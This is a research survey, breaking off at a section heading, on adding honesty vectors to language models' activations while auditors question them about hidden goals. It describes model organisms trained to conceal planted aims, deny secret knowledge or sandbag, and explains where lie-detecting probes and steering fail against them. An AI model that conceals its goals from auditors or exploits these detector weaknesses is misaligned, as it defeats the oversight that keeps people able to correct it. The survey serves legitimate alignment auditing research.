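# Honesty-direction steering while questioning language models about their own goals

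## What honesty steering is meant to add to an interview

Honesty steering changes a language model's answers by altering its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the input text to the next word. Researchers first look for a pattern in the activations that separates the model's honest replies from its dishonest ones. They then add that pattern to the activations during a new conversation and read the model's replies. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same. Much of this work concerns lies about facts or past conduct. Auditors, who examine a model for aims or habits that its developers did not intend, have also tried the technique on the harder question of what the model itself is trying to do.

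Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it pursues any aim its developers did not intend, and the model says no. The auditor then repeats the question word for word with an honesty vector added to the model's activations, and the model says yes and describes the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this comparison. For every question, the tool runs the model with and without steering in parallel and returns the two replies side by side. It keeps a separate conversation for each, so the auditor can follow up on either.

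The honesty vector is computed from a scripted conversation with two contrasting replies. A system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) casts the model as a parenting adviser who plays down signs that a child needs medical help. A user asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. In one reply, the model begins "No, I have no such goals". In the other, it says yes, "to be completely honest", and calls the fact unfortunate. In an audit, the model writes its own replies, and researchers hope the vector will move it from something like the denial to something like the admission.

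Auditors want honesty steering because a model with a hidden aim and a model without one can deny having one in identical words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when models falsely deny knowing something. Concealed cases matter most because misalignment is hardest to correct when the model hides it, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) contrasts questioning with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe can at best indicate whether a hidden objective exists, while questioning can reveal what the objective is.

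Steering also adds little delay. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, timed a large open model at about 61 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word) with or without it. The auditor must be able to change the model's activations, which rules out models behind a closed interface. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the same team's informal account, notes that auditors usually have that access. The evidence is mixed on whether steering helps in practice. On models from the same benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering made an automated investigator less successful, while Herbster and colleagues found that their version roughly doubled its success.

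### The vector and where it goes

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it, and after the last layer the model uses the list to choose the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of the residual stream. An experimenter can also add numbers to the stream, and all the later layers will read them.

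An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space. Early work on steering assumed that models represent concepts as directions, so an activation further along the honesty direction would contain more of whatever the model represents as honesty. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of how to find such a direction. The model is run on inputs that tell it to be honest and on inputs that tell it to lie, and the activations from the second set are subtracted from those from the first. Other methods do not all isolate the same thing.

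The basic operation is then a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position before steering, and h′ is what the next layer receives. The steering vector v points in the honesty direction, and the coefficient α is a number that sets how strongly v acts. A positive α pushes the model towards honesty, a negative α pushes it towards lying, and zero has no effect. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried both signs in *Representation Engineering*. When asked for a fact about the world, their model said that Everest is the highest mountain. With the vector subtracted, it said that the highest mountain is in the United States. When a prompt told the model to lie, adding the vector made it name Everest again.

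The effect of a given α depends on the length of v. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that its length equals the gap between the average honest reply and the average dishonest one. Suppose dishonest replies average −1 along the direction and honest replies average +3. The gap is 4, so α = 1 moves a typical dishonest activation to +3, the honest average. α = 4 worked best for them with this simple addition, and it would move the same activation to +15. Sheshadri and colleagues use α = 0.75, but their vector is the raw difference between two activations, so the two coefficients are not comparable.

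In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered models for traits such as sycophancy and found that large steering coefficients degrade the text. Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 2. Higher values drew out more evidence of hidden behaviour but made the prose less coherent, so they chose 0.75 as a compromise. A steered answer may therefore come from a state that the model seldom or never reaches without steering, which matters when the answer is surprising.

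The experimenter must also choose which layer and which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues tested all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and got their best results at layer 26. Sheshadri and colleagues steer the same model at layer 40. They add the vector at every token, including the system prompt and the question, while Panickssery and colleagues add it only after the user's prompt.

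The choice of which tokens to steer matters a great deal. Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama to conceal a failure and had another language model score its honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 24 without steering, 38 with the vector applied only to the reply tokens, and 75 with it applied to all tokens. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed the same pattern (31, 45 and 80). They suspect that steering over the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the reply begins. If they are right, part of the gain comes from weakening that instruction rather than from getting the model to reveal what it would otherwise conceal. A goal learned in training comes with no such instruction in the prompt, so that part of the gain might not carry over to questions about goals.

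### Four things that "honest" can mean

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful if it avoids saying what is false, and honest if it says what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. It lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that most leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but still lied readily under pressure.

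Herbster and colleagues train and test their vector on a more demanding standard than either. In their scenarios, the system prompt tells the model about a specific mistake it made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. A reply that dodges the question scores as dishonest even if it contains no false statements, because the scale measures how much the model discloses. Non-committal avoidance scores between 45 and 59 points, and only full disclosure scores 90 or more.

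Then there is tone. Phrases such as "to be completely honest" make a reply sound frank and guarantee nothing about its content.

These can differ widely. Suppose a model has a habit of drawing users into emotional attachment, one of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in their models. The model wrongly believes that its hidden purpose is to collect personal details, and it has been keeping this secret. Asked what its goal is, it might give any of these replies.

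| Reply | True? | Matches its belief? | Discloses what it held back? | Sounds frank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I try to give useful answers." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "I'll be completely open with you: I have no hidden aims." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "To be blunt, I am here to collect your personal details." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I encourage people to become attached to me" (offered as a decoy) | Yes | No | No | No |

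An auditor who checks the replies against the training record will mark the confession about personal details wrong, even though it is honest in Zou and colleagues' sense, and the remark about attachment right, even though it is a lie. A tool's score at uncovering planted behaviours is therefore not a reliable measure of whether it makes the model more honest. A vector that acted on tone alone would be as likely to produce the second reply as the third.

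### The argument for believing the steered answer

Why should the auditor in the opening interview believe the yes over the no? The reasoning needs four premises.

1. The model holds a belief about what it pursues.
2. Its ordinary answer departs from that belief.
3. The direction governs whether the model says what it believes.
4. Adding the vector does not raise admissions regardless of their truth.

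If all four hold, the steered answer is better evidence about the model's goal than the ordinary one.

In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the experimenters supply the material for premises 1 and 2 through the system prompt, which states the failure and then orders the model to deflect. Nobody does this for a goal that a model has picked up in training. The model's ordinary denial of such a goal might be a lie, or it might be a stock phrase that training has made habitual. The blog version of *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving therefore hold in *Did you lie?* that tests of lie detectors need models that verifiably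 believe the opposite of what they say.

Premise 2 is also odd because it assumes part of what the audit is meant to find out. A clean model, one without the hidden aim, already says what it believes when it denies having one, so steering should not change its denial. Experimenters can check this consequence of the argument if they have clean models to question.

The Everest demonstration is the right kind of evidence for premise 3, because the same vector moves the model both towards and away from an answer it evidently knows. But it tests only a factual question. The vector might instead make the model play a frank character, adopting what such a character would say and how they would say it, whether or not it is true. The two explanations are hard to tell apart on factual questions, since a frank character would also say Everest. But a frank character in a story about AI might be expected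 to have secret aims, and a model playing that character could invent some when asked.

False admissions would undermine premise 4, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that honesty-steered models often admit to misalignment they do not have. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of models with a hidden aim admit it when asked plainly, and that 2% of clean models falsely admit to one. An admission is then five times as likely from a model with a hidden aim as from a clean one. Now suppose steering raises the two rates to 80% and 60%. Models with a hidden aim admit it eight times as often, but an admission is now only 1.3 times as likely from one of them as from a clean model. Denials become more informative, because a steered denial is twice as likely from a clean model (40% against 20%), whereas an ordinary denial was almost equally likely from both (98% against 90%). If premise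 4 fails, then, steered admissions, the result auditors most want, would be poor evidence of a hidden aim, but steered denials could still have some value.

Premise 1 needs the unstated assumption that the model's belief about its goal is roughly right, because the premises are only about that belief and the conclusion is about the goal itself. A model that is sincerely mistaken about itself, like the one that thinks it collects personal details, would still give a sincere wrong answer under perfect honesty steering. A model can learn the height of Everest from a great deal of text, but it is much less clear what would give it an accurate belief about its own aims.

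## Whether the model has a belief about its goals to report

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires an intention to deceive. Researchers who study language models often drop that condition, as Cooney, Africa and Irving do in *Did you lie?*.

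Researchers can easily check whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France. They can ask it for the capital in twenty different phrasings, or have it plan a visit to the French parliament, and get Paris every time. If the model then answers "Lyon" under a system prompt that tells it to mislead, they have good grounds for calling the answer a lie. The check works because the model has no reason to hide the capital in the other conversations.

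It may be hard to test whether a model believes "my goal is X", because a model that hides its goal may do so whenever anyone asks, leaving no neutral conversation to compare with. Behavior is also weaker evidence of a model's beliefs about its goals than of its beliefs about the world. If a model plans a trip to Paris to see the parliament, that is evidence that it believes the parliament is there. Drawing users into emotional attachment is evidence that a model has that habit, but the model may not believe it does, just as people can habitually interrupt their colleagues without believing that they interrupt.

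Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict what it does. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of the three can often infer the third. Observers can safely guess an animal's desires (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and so infer its beliefs from its actions. They are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, and its only actions in a chat are more text. On this view, a model's belief about its own goal ought to have some effect that the goal alone does not. For example, the belief might let the model predict its own behaviour or warn a user about it.

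### Four explanations of one denial

If a model draws users into emotional attachment but answers "no" when an auditor asks about hidden aims, at least four states could have produced that answer.

| Why the model says no | What it believes about the aim | Is it lying? | The best that honesty steering could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | That it has the aim | Yes | Get it to name the aim |
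| Unawareness | Nothing either way | No | Get it to say that it does not know |
| Sincere error | That it has no such aim | No | Leave the denial as it is |
| Reflex | Possibly something, but the belief plays no part in the reply | No | Interrupt the habit, so that any belief can affect the reply |

Concealment is the only case that satisfies the first two premises, that the model has a belief about its goal and that its ordinary answer departs from that belief. It may also be the most important case. Cooney, Africa and Irving suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, since it would have to pursue a coherent strategy across separate conversations without getting caught. They also think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest.

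Some evidence suggests that unawareness is common. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it at least as well (0.35). The models seemed to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

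The models could in principle have known the correct answer and withheld it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also tried a deniable format, in which a model reports only how many items on a list apply to it. This format failed where direct questions failed, which counts against concealment. Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their models learned from examples to choose whichever answer had a star beside it, then justified the choice from the content of the question. The part of the computation that wrote the justification may have had no access to the reason for the choice, in which case the model was inventing a reason without concealing the real one.

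Other experiments provide more evidence of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to prefer risky gambles and found that the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models which had become harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training made them safer. The effect was clear in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code. These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, since a model may be able to report a broad trait that training has recently given it and still be poor at predicting when it will lie or give way. Models could be able to report a hidden goal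 as they do these broad traits, or they could be as poor at reporting it as they are at predicting their behaviour in particular situations.

Sincere error is harder to separate from concealment. When a behaviour was harmful, Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted that they would do it about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. The models might believe this flattering account or merely be giving it, and honesty steering could help show which. If they know better, steered predictions should track their behaviour more closely. If steering raises the predicted rates but not their correlation with behaviour, it has only made the models describe themselves more negatively.

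Models can also confess to goals they don't have. Cooney, Africa and Irving put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues used for their main steering experiments. It wrongly confessed on four of them. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret one. This looks more like the lack of a settled belief than a false belief. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours it had not been trained to have, Llama wrongly confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Much of the steering evidence therefore comes from a model whose self-reports are unreliable even without steering.

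A model may also deny having hidden goals by reflex. Smith and colleagues point out that models sometimes deny abilities they plainly show in other contexts, perhaps because training has taught them a stock refusal. "I have no hidden goals" could be a similar stock phrase. If the model produces it without drawing on any belief about its goals, there may be no dishonest process for the vector to switch off. A strong enough vector could still disrupt the phrase, but the model's new answer would not necessarily be something it had been concealing.

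### Why confirmed examples of deception are scarce

To test whether steering works on concealment, researchers need models they know are concealing something. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are very hard to obtain. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they think most available examples have a simpler explanation.

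Some deceptive behaviour may be reflexive. A stick insect deceives predators without planning anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden is a harder case. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like that dog. To find out whether a model is planning to deceive, researchers have to vary the situation in many ways and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan.

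Another explanation is that the model is role-playing. One scenario in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions describing its posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it very often answered AI safety researcher. A model that takes the prompt for a writing exercise may not be lying, just as a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying.

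A prompt can also change what the model believes about itself. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and stopped only after long interrogation or something close to a jailbreak. After the MASK scenarios, or a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen, telling it to stop role-playing was usually enough. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. Their comparison does not quite rule out that Gemini was just obeying the prompt, because "stop role-playing" cancels an instruction to pretend but has no obvious bearing on a statement of fact. In either case, the system prompt determined what Gemini said about itself. An auditor who asks about goals under such a prompt may get an honest answer about the assigned character.

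Ordinary fine-tuning does not avoid these problems. The experimenter decides what to train, but the training shapes the model's behaviour, and the same tests are still needed to find out whether the model has also acquired a belief. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder, because the model then stops showing the most obvious evidence. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect more of the model's behaviour than what it says about them.

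Later work supports their worry about labels. Hopkins and colleagues collected apparent lies by comparing each model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. They then had another language model review the cases with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Trained liars with verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In their view, none of the seven came with enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lying. For three families, including AuditBench, the makers had checked only that the trained behaviour appeared. Another of these three consists of models that deliberately underperform on tests, and its makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".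 For three other families, the makers had kept the secret itself, or the exact triggers used in testing, out of the training data, but a learned link between inputs and outputs could still explain the results.

The best case was the Gender Secret family of models, which tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender. Even here the belief was inconsistent. Cooney, Africa and Irving found that an earlier model trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

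They then built their own model organisms from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the visible reply, so that a belief could appear in the reasoning while the reply denied it. They first wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its reply. They ran the model on about 2,000 questions written for that behaviour, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had a second model tidy the transcripts. They discarded transcripts whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief, then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the rest. Seven behaviours on two Qwen models would have made 14 organisms, but one did not lie consistently, which left 13.

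Since the training included the reasoning, the reasoning might also be a reflex. The team tested this with new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The Gender Secret models acted on the trained belief in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. Models trained to fail at maths in English reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths problems. Rates below 100% are expected, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief.

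This is the most careful verification so far that trained liars believe what they deny, but it is weakest for beliefs about the model's own goals. The Gender Secret belief is about the user. The maths models come closer to a belief about goals, since their reasoning includes an intention of their own. The seven organisms with AuditBench-style behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion, were not tested on new tasks, so the case for their beliefs rests on the filtered reasoning. Cooney, Africa and Irving also acknowledge a circularity. To prove that a model believes what it denies, a researcher must already have caught the lie somewhere, so the test excludes the best-hidden lies.

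The team then tried four lie detectors. The table gives the median balanced accuracy for three of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies identified as lies and the share of honest replies identified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
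| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage because the team had selected these organisms for having readable beliefs in their reasoning.

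The Apollo probe failed partly because its threshold for separating lies from honest replies was in the wrong place. It still ranked a lie above an honest reply about 75% of the time, down from 91%. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when a system prompt produced the Gender Secret behaviour, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline on the version trained to show that behaviour.

The Apollo probe is relevant to steering because, like some honesty vectors, it comes from contrasting prompts that encourage honesty with prompts that encourage deception. If such a direction barely separates trained lies from honest replies, there is less reason to expect that adding it will turn the lies into honest replies. This does not rule out steering, since a direction can be poor at classifying replies and still be good at changing them. Steering these 13 organisms, which the team has released, would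 be a more direct test.

### Confessions before concealment training

One reply to the survey's verdict on AuditBench is that the benchmark's models often admitted their planted behaviours before a second round of training taught them not to. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the behaviours. The reply is strongest for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, all of which confessed frequently at that stage. But those documents were about a fictitious model called PRISM-4, the name that the system prompt later gives to the model under audit. The model may therefore be recalling a fact about PRISM-4, much as it recalls the capital of France. Honesty steering could still bring out that true information for an auditor.

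The reply is much weaker for models that learned from example conversations. Most of these models did not confess reliably even before the second round of training, as one would expect if they had learned a habit without forming a belief about it. The early confessions also don't establish what happens after the second round, which trained the models on confessions rewritten to remove the admission. This could produce deliberate concealment, or a reflexive answer that leaves the belief intact but unused. If honesty steering works by getting models to report beliefs they already hold, it should therefore work better on the document-trained models than on those trained on conversations.

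## How honesty and truthfulness directions are built

Whether steering can get a model to report its beliefs about itself depends on what the steering vector represents, which in turn depends on the example text used to build it. Subtracting the model's activations on dishonest examples from its activations on honest ones captures every consistent difference between the two sets, including differences the researchers did not intend. If the honest examples begin with "yes" more often, adding the vector will push the model towards "yes" as well as towards honesty.

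### Instructions to be honest

Zou and colleagues built their honesty direction from true statements about the world. They placed each statement after two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world" and the other saying "a dishonest person" instead. The researchers supplied the statement as the model's reply, so the reply is true even under the dishonest instruction.

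They then cut the statement off after each token in turn and record the activations at the cut. Suppose the statement is "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", cut off just before "blue". A model playing an honest person should be about to write "blue whale", while a model playing a dishonest one may be about to name another animal. So even though the reply so far is identical, the activations can differ because the model is preparing to say different things. The activations can also differ just because one prompt contains the word "dishonest".

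Next, the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other, pair by pair, and scale every difference to the same length. They then use principal component analysis to find the line along which the differences spread out most. This method measures spread around the average, so a shift shared by all the differences would be lost when the average is subtracted. To avoid this, the researchers reverse the sign of every other difference. For example, shifts of 4, 4, 4 and 4 become 4, −4, 4 and −4, so the line of greatest spread runs along the shift. The analysis doesn't identify which end of the line is honest, so the researchers use the instruction labels to choose the sign. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

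The resulting vector correctly identified which of the two instructions the model had received in more than 90% of new examples. The researchers built these examples from true statements, so the score does not show whether the vector can separate true statements from false ones. A vector that only detected the word "dishonest" in the prompt could score just as well.

Zou and colleagues also tried the vector on conversations with no such instruction. In one, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook has to report an exam grade. The dishonesty reading rose when the user added that the student could not afford a bad grade and the model answered that it would claim a B+. This is better evidence, because the pressure to lie came from the situation. But the reading also rose when the model was only discussing lying, such as on the words "say that I did better" in a sentence that went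 on to recommend honesty. An interview about hidden aims is largely talk about hiding things, so it might move the activations along this direction regardless of what the model believes.

Later researchers kept the basic design and changed the instructions. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings on 306 pairs with identical true replies. Some asked the model to be sincere or insincere, and others asked it to give accurate or inaccurate information. They kept the wording that produced the best lie detector. For both Qwen models they studied, that wording was about accuracy and did not mention honesty. They used the same data to build a steering vector, which could therefore be described as an accuracy vector.

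*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses 200 pairs of requests, one for a lie and one for the truth (such as "factually" describing the capital of France), and again takes the first principal component. It steers at layers 10 to 15, partly because the vector put the request for a lie on the correct side in all 200 pairs. The vector was built from those same pairs, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would do on new cases.

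*AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses the most minimal contrast. Its two texts contain the same question, differ only in a phrase that gives the model an honest or a dishonest persona, and stop before the reply begins. The reasoning is that if the two texts lead to different replies, something in the activations at the last token already determines which reply follows. The only human judgement in the data is the choice of the words "honest" and "dishonest", so the honest side of the contrast contains the word "honest" and whatever the model associates with it.

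A direction that separates two kinds of text well may still be useless for steering. *AntiPaSTO* makes this objection to both principal components and averages, and trains its intervention further for that reason. Zou and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction for how pleasant a scenario is, and the direction with the highest classification accuracy hardly changed what the model wrote. In a first pilot, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) added a dishonesty direction to honest models, which had negligible or inconsistent effects on how often they answered incorrectly.

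Zou and colleagues got much larger effects from a vector recalculated for every question than from a fixed one. They ran each question twice, once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, and steered with the difference in the model's activations. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%, compared with 42.4% for a fixed vector. A recalculated vector can carry information about which answer to the question being asked is true, whereas a fixed vector, such as the one Sheshadri and colleagues use, has to rely on something that many questions have in common.

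### Averages of differences

Panickssery and colleagues replace the principal component with a plain average. Their examples are multiple-choice questions. Each appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the other letter. The vector for layer L is:

v = (1/N) Σ [a_L(p, c⁺) − a_L(p, c⁻)]

Here N is the number of questions, p is a question, c⁺ and c⁻ are the two answer letters, and a_L is the activation at layer L, read at the answer letter.

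The design is meant to isolate the trait. Both versions contain the same question, so the subtraction largely removes the question's subject. Averaging over hundreds of questions tends to cancel differences that vary from one question to the next, leaving those that are consistent across questions.

If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A, because the model's activations always differ between A and B. If the sycophantic answer is A for half of the questions and B for the other half, the letter's contribution cancels out.

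Panickssery and colleagues steered seven traits, of which the closest to honesty was hallucination. Averaging is a general method, and Casademunt and colleagues used it for their accuracy pairs.

### One admission and one denial

Sheshadri and colleagues build their vector from a single pair of replies from 2025 work by Wang and colleagues. Because they don't average over several pairs, every difference between the two replies goes into the vector.

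The pair consists of the parenting adviser's admission and denial, which Casademunt and colleagues print in full. In the system prompt, the adviser is a child psychologist with a long list of credentials who is told to present weight loss as a growth spurt, attribute frequent headaches to attention-seeking, and recommend against professional evaluation of behavioural problems.

The honest reply is yes, "to be completely honest", while the dishonest reply is no, followed by a claim to be "a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant".

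Given the system prompt, the admission is true and the denial is false, but the replies also differ in other ways. In the admission, the model says yes, says it is being frank, and expresses regret. In the denial, it says no and does neither of the other two. It also drops the psychologist role and gives the standard self-description of an AI assistant, so adding the vector may push the model away from describing itself that way. Both replies contain the word "honest", though in the denial it is part of a false boast. Casademunt and colleagues read the activations at the end of each reply, after the model has processed all of these differences.

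Auditors like this pair because its honest side is about the model's own purpose. However, as in Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the model is admitting something it can read in the system prompt.

The pair itself does not separate honesty from admission, but the vector seems to capture more than admission. Casademunt and colleagues also found that it improved a model's answers about censored history, where the interviewer has not accused the model of anything.

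### Correct answers from honest characters

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, built an honesty direction for a Llama 2 model from correct and incorrect answers to questions about whether a claim is true, such as the claim that the largest flower in the world is the daisy. Every correct answer comes with an instruction to pretend to be always honest, and every incorrect one with an instruction to pretend to be "dishonest when it serves you". Averaging over these pairs therefore cannot separate the accuracy of the answer from the role the model is told to play.

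The position where Ackerman read the activations for steering, the line break just before the word "Answer", matters even more. This kind of model processes text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the line break, the model has processed the instruction and the claim but not the supplied answer, so the correct and incorrect answers cannot have affected a vector taken there. The vector reflects the difference between instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, along with whatever answer the model was about to give as a result. In practice, this is close to Zou and colleagues' construction.

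Ackerman had two other language models compare steered and ordinary answers to 20 morally awkward questions. When the vector was added, one judge found the steered answer more honest in 60% of cases and the ordinary answer more honest in 20%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). When the vector was subtracted, the same judge found the ordinary answer more honest in 80% of cases and the steered one in 5%. Adding the vector had little effect on questions about common misconceptions. The vector seems to have been better at making the model lie than at making it tell the truth, perhaps because the model was already fairly honest. Ackerman warns that isolating a behaviour from everything that accompanies it takes "considerable care".

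*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) directly compares reading positions. It builds directions from deception that a model is told to commit and from deception that it commits without being told to, reading each direction either at the last token of the prompt or from the response. Subtracting the direction should then reduce deception on new prompts that don't tell the model to deceive.

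Among the directions built from unrequested deception, the one read at the end of the prompt cut deceptive omission from 49.7 to 14.0. The one read from the response left omission at 55.2, within the range for six random directions (44.7 to 59.9), and raised fabrication from 6.2 to 20.4. At the same strength, both directions built from requested deception reduced omission and fabrication more than any of the random directions did. This supports building directions from instructions, even when the aim is to reduce deception that nobody asked for.

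### Pushing attention heads towards true answers

An older method uses true and false answers with no persona attached. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) takes its examples from OpenAI's *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, one question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the correct answer is that they pass through your digestive system.

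The method acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head computes a small vector, and the layer adds the results to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads.

1. The researchers run the model on 5,918 combinations of a question and an answer and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they train a probe on four fifths of the data to tell true answers from false ones, and test it on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance. The best is right 83.3% of the time.
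3. They keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main experiments, and leave the others alone.
4. For each of these heads, they find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. They also measure how much the head's output normally varies along that direction.
5. While the model writes a new answer, they push each chosen head along its direction at every token.

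In symbols, the attention step of a layer becomes:

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕx) + ασₕθₕ)

The residual stream is x before the step and x′ after it. For head h, Pₕ converts the stream into the head's smaller space, Attₕ mixes in information from other tokens, and Qₕ converts the result back. These are all part of ordinary attention, and the new term is ασₕθₕ, where θₕ is the head's true-answer direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of its output along that direction, and α is the coefficient. θₕ is zero for heads the researchers did not choose.

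Scaling by the standard deviation keeps the shift in proportion to each head's normal variation. With α = 15, the value Li and colleagues chose, a head with a standard deviation of 0.2 shifts by 3, and one with a standard deviation of 0.02 shifts by 0.3. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range.

The results were impressive for 2023. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues report the share of true answers and a combined score, which multiplies that share by the share of informative answers. The last column shows the share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers.

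| Model | True answers, before and after | Informative answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% |

As α rises, the model answers "I have no comment" more often (last column), which counts as true. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% for truth, as Li and colleagues point out, but an auditor who asked about its goals would learn nothing.

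In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, steering along a random direction raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 32.3%, while steering along the difference of averages raised it to 45.1%. Disturbing the model therefore does not by itself explain the gain. But a prompt containing worked examples scored about as well on truthfulness as steering did (49.5% against 49.1%), with no loss of informativeness.

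In the same comparison, using the probe's own weights as the direction reached only 36.3%. A good classifier can make a poor steering vector. Suppose, for example, that true answers raise one number in the activations by 0.1 with almost no variation, and raise another by 5 with a lot of variation. A classifier will give more weight to the first number because it is more reliable, although most of the difference between true and false answers is in the second. Steering along the classifier's direction then mostly changes a number that barely moves in ordinary use.

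Classifier weights can still work. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a newer vector that uses them and is built from a model's own replies under aligned and malicious system prompts.

### Why TruthfulQA says little about goals

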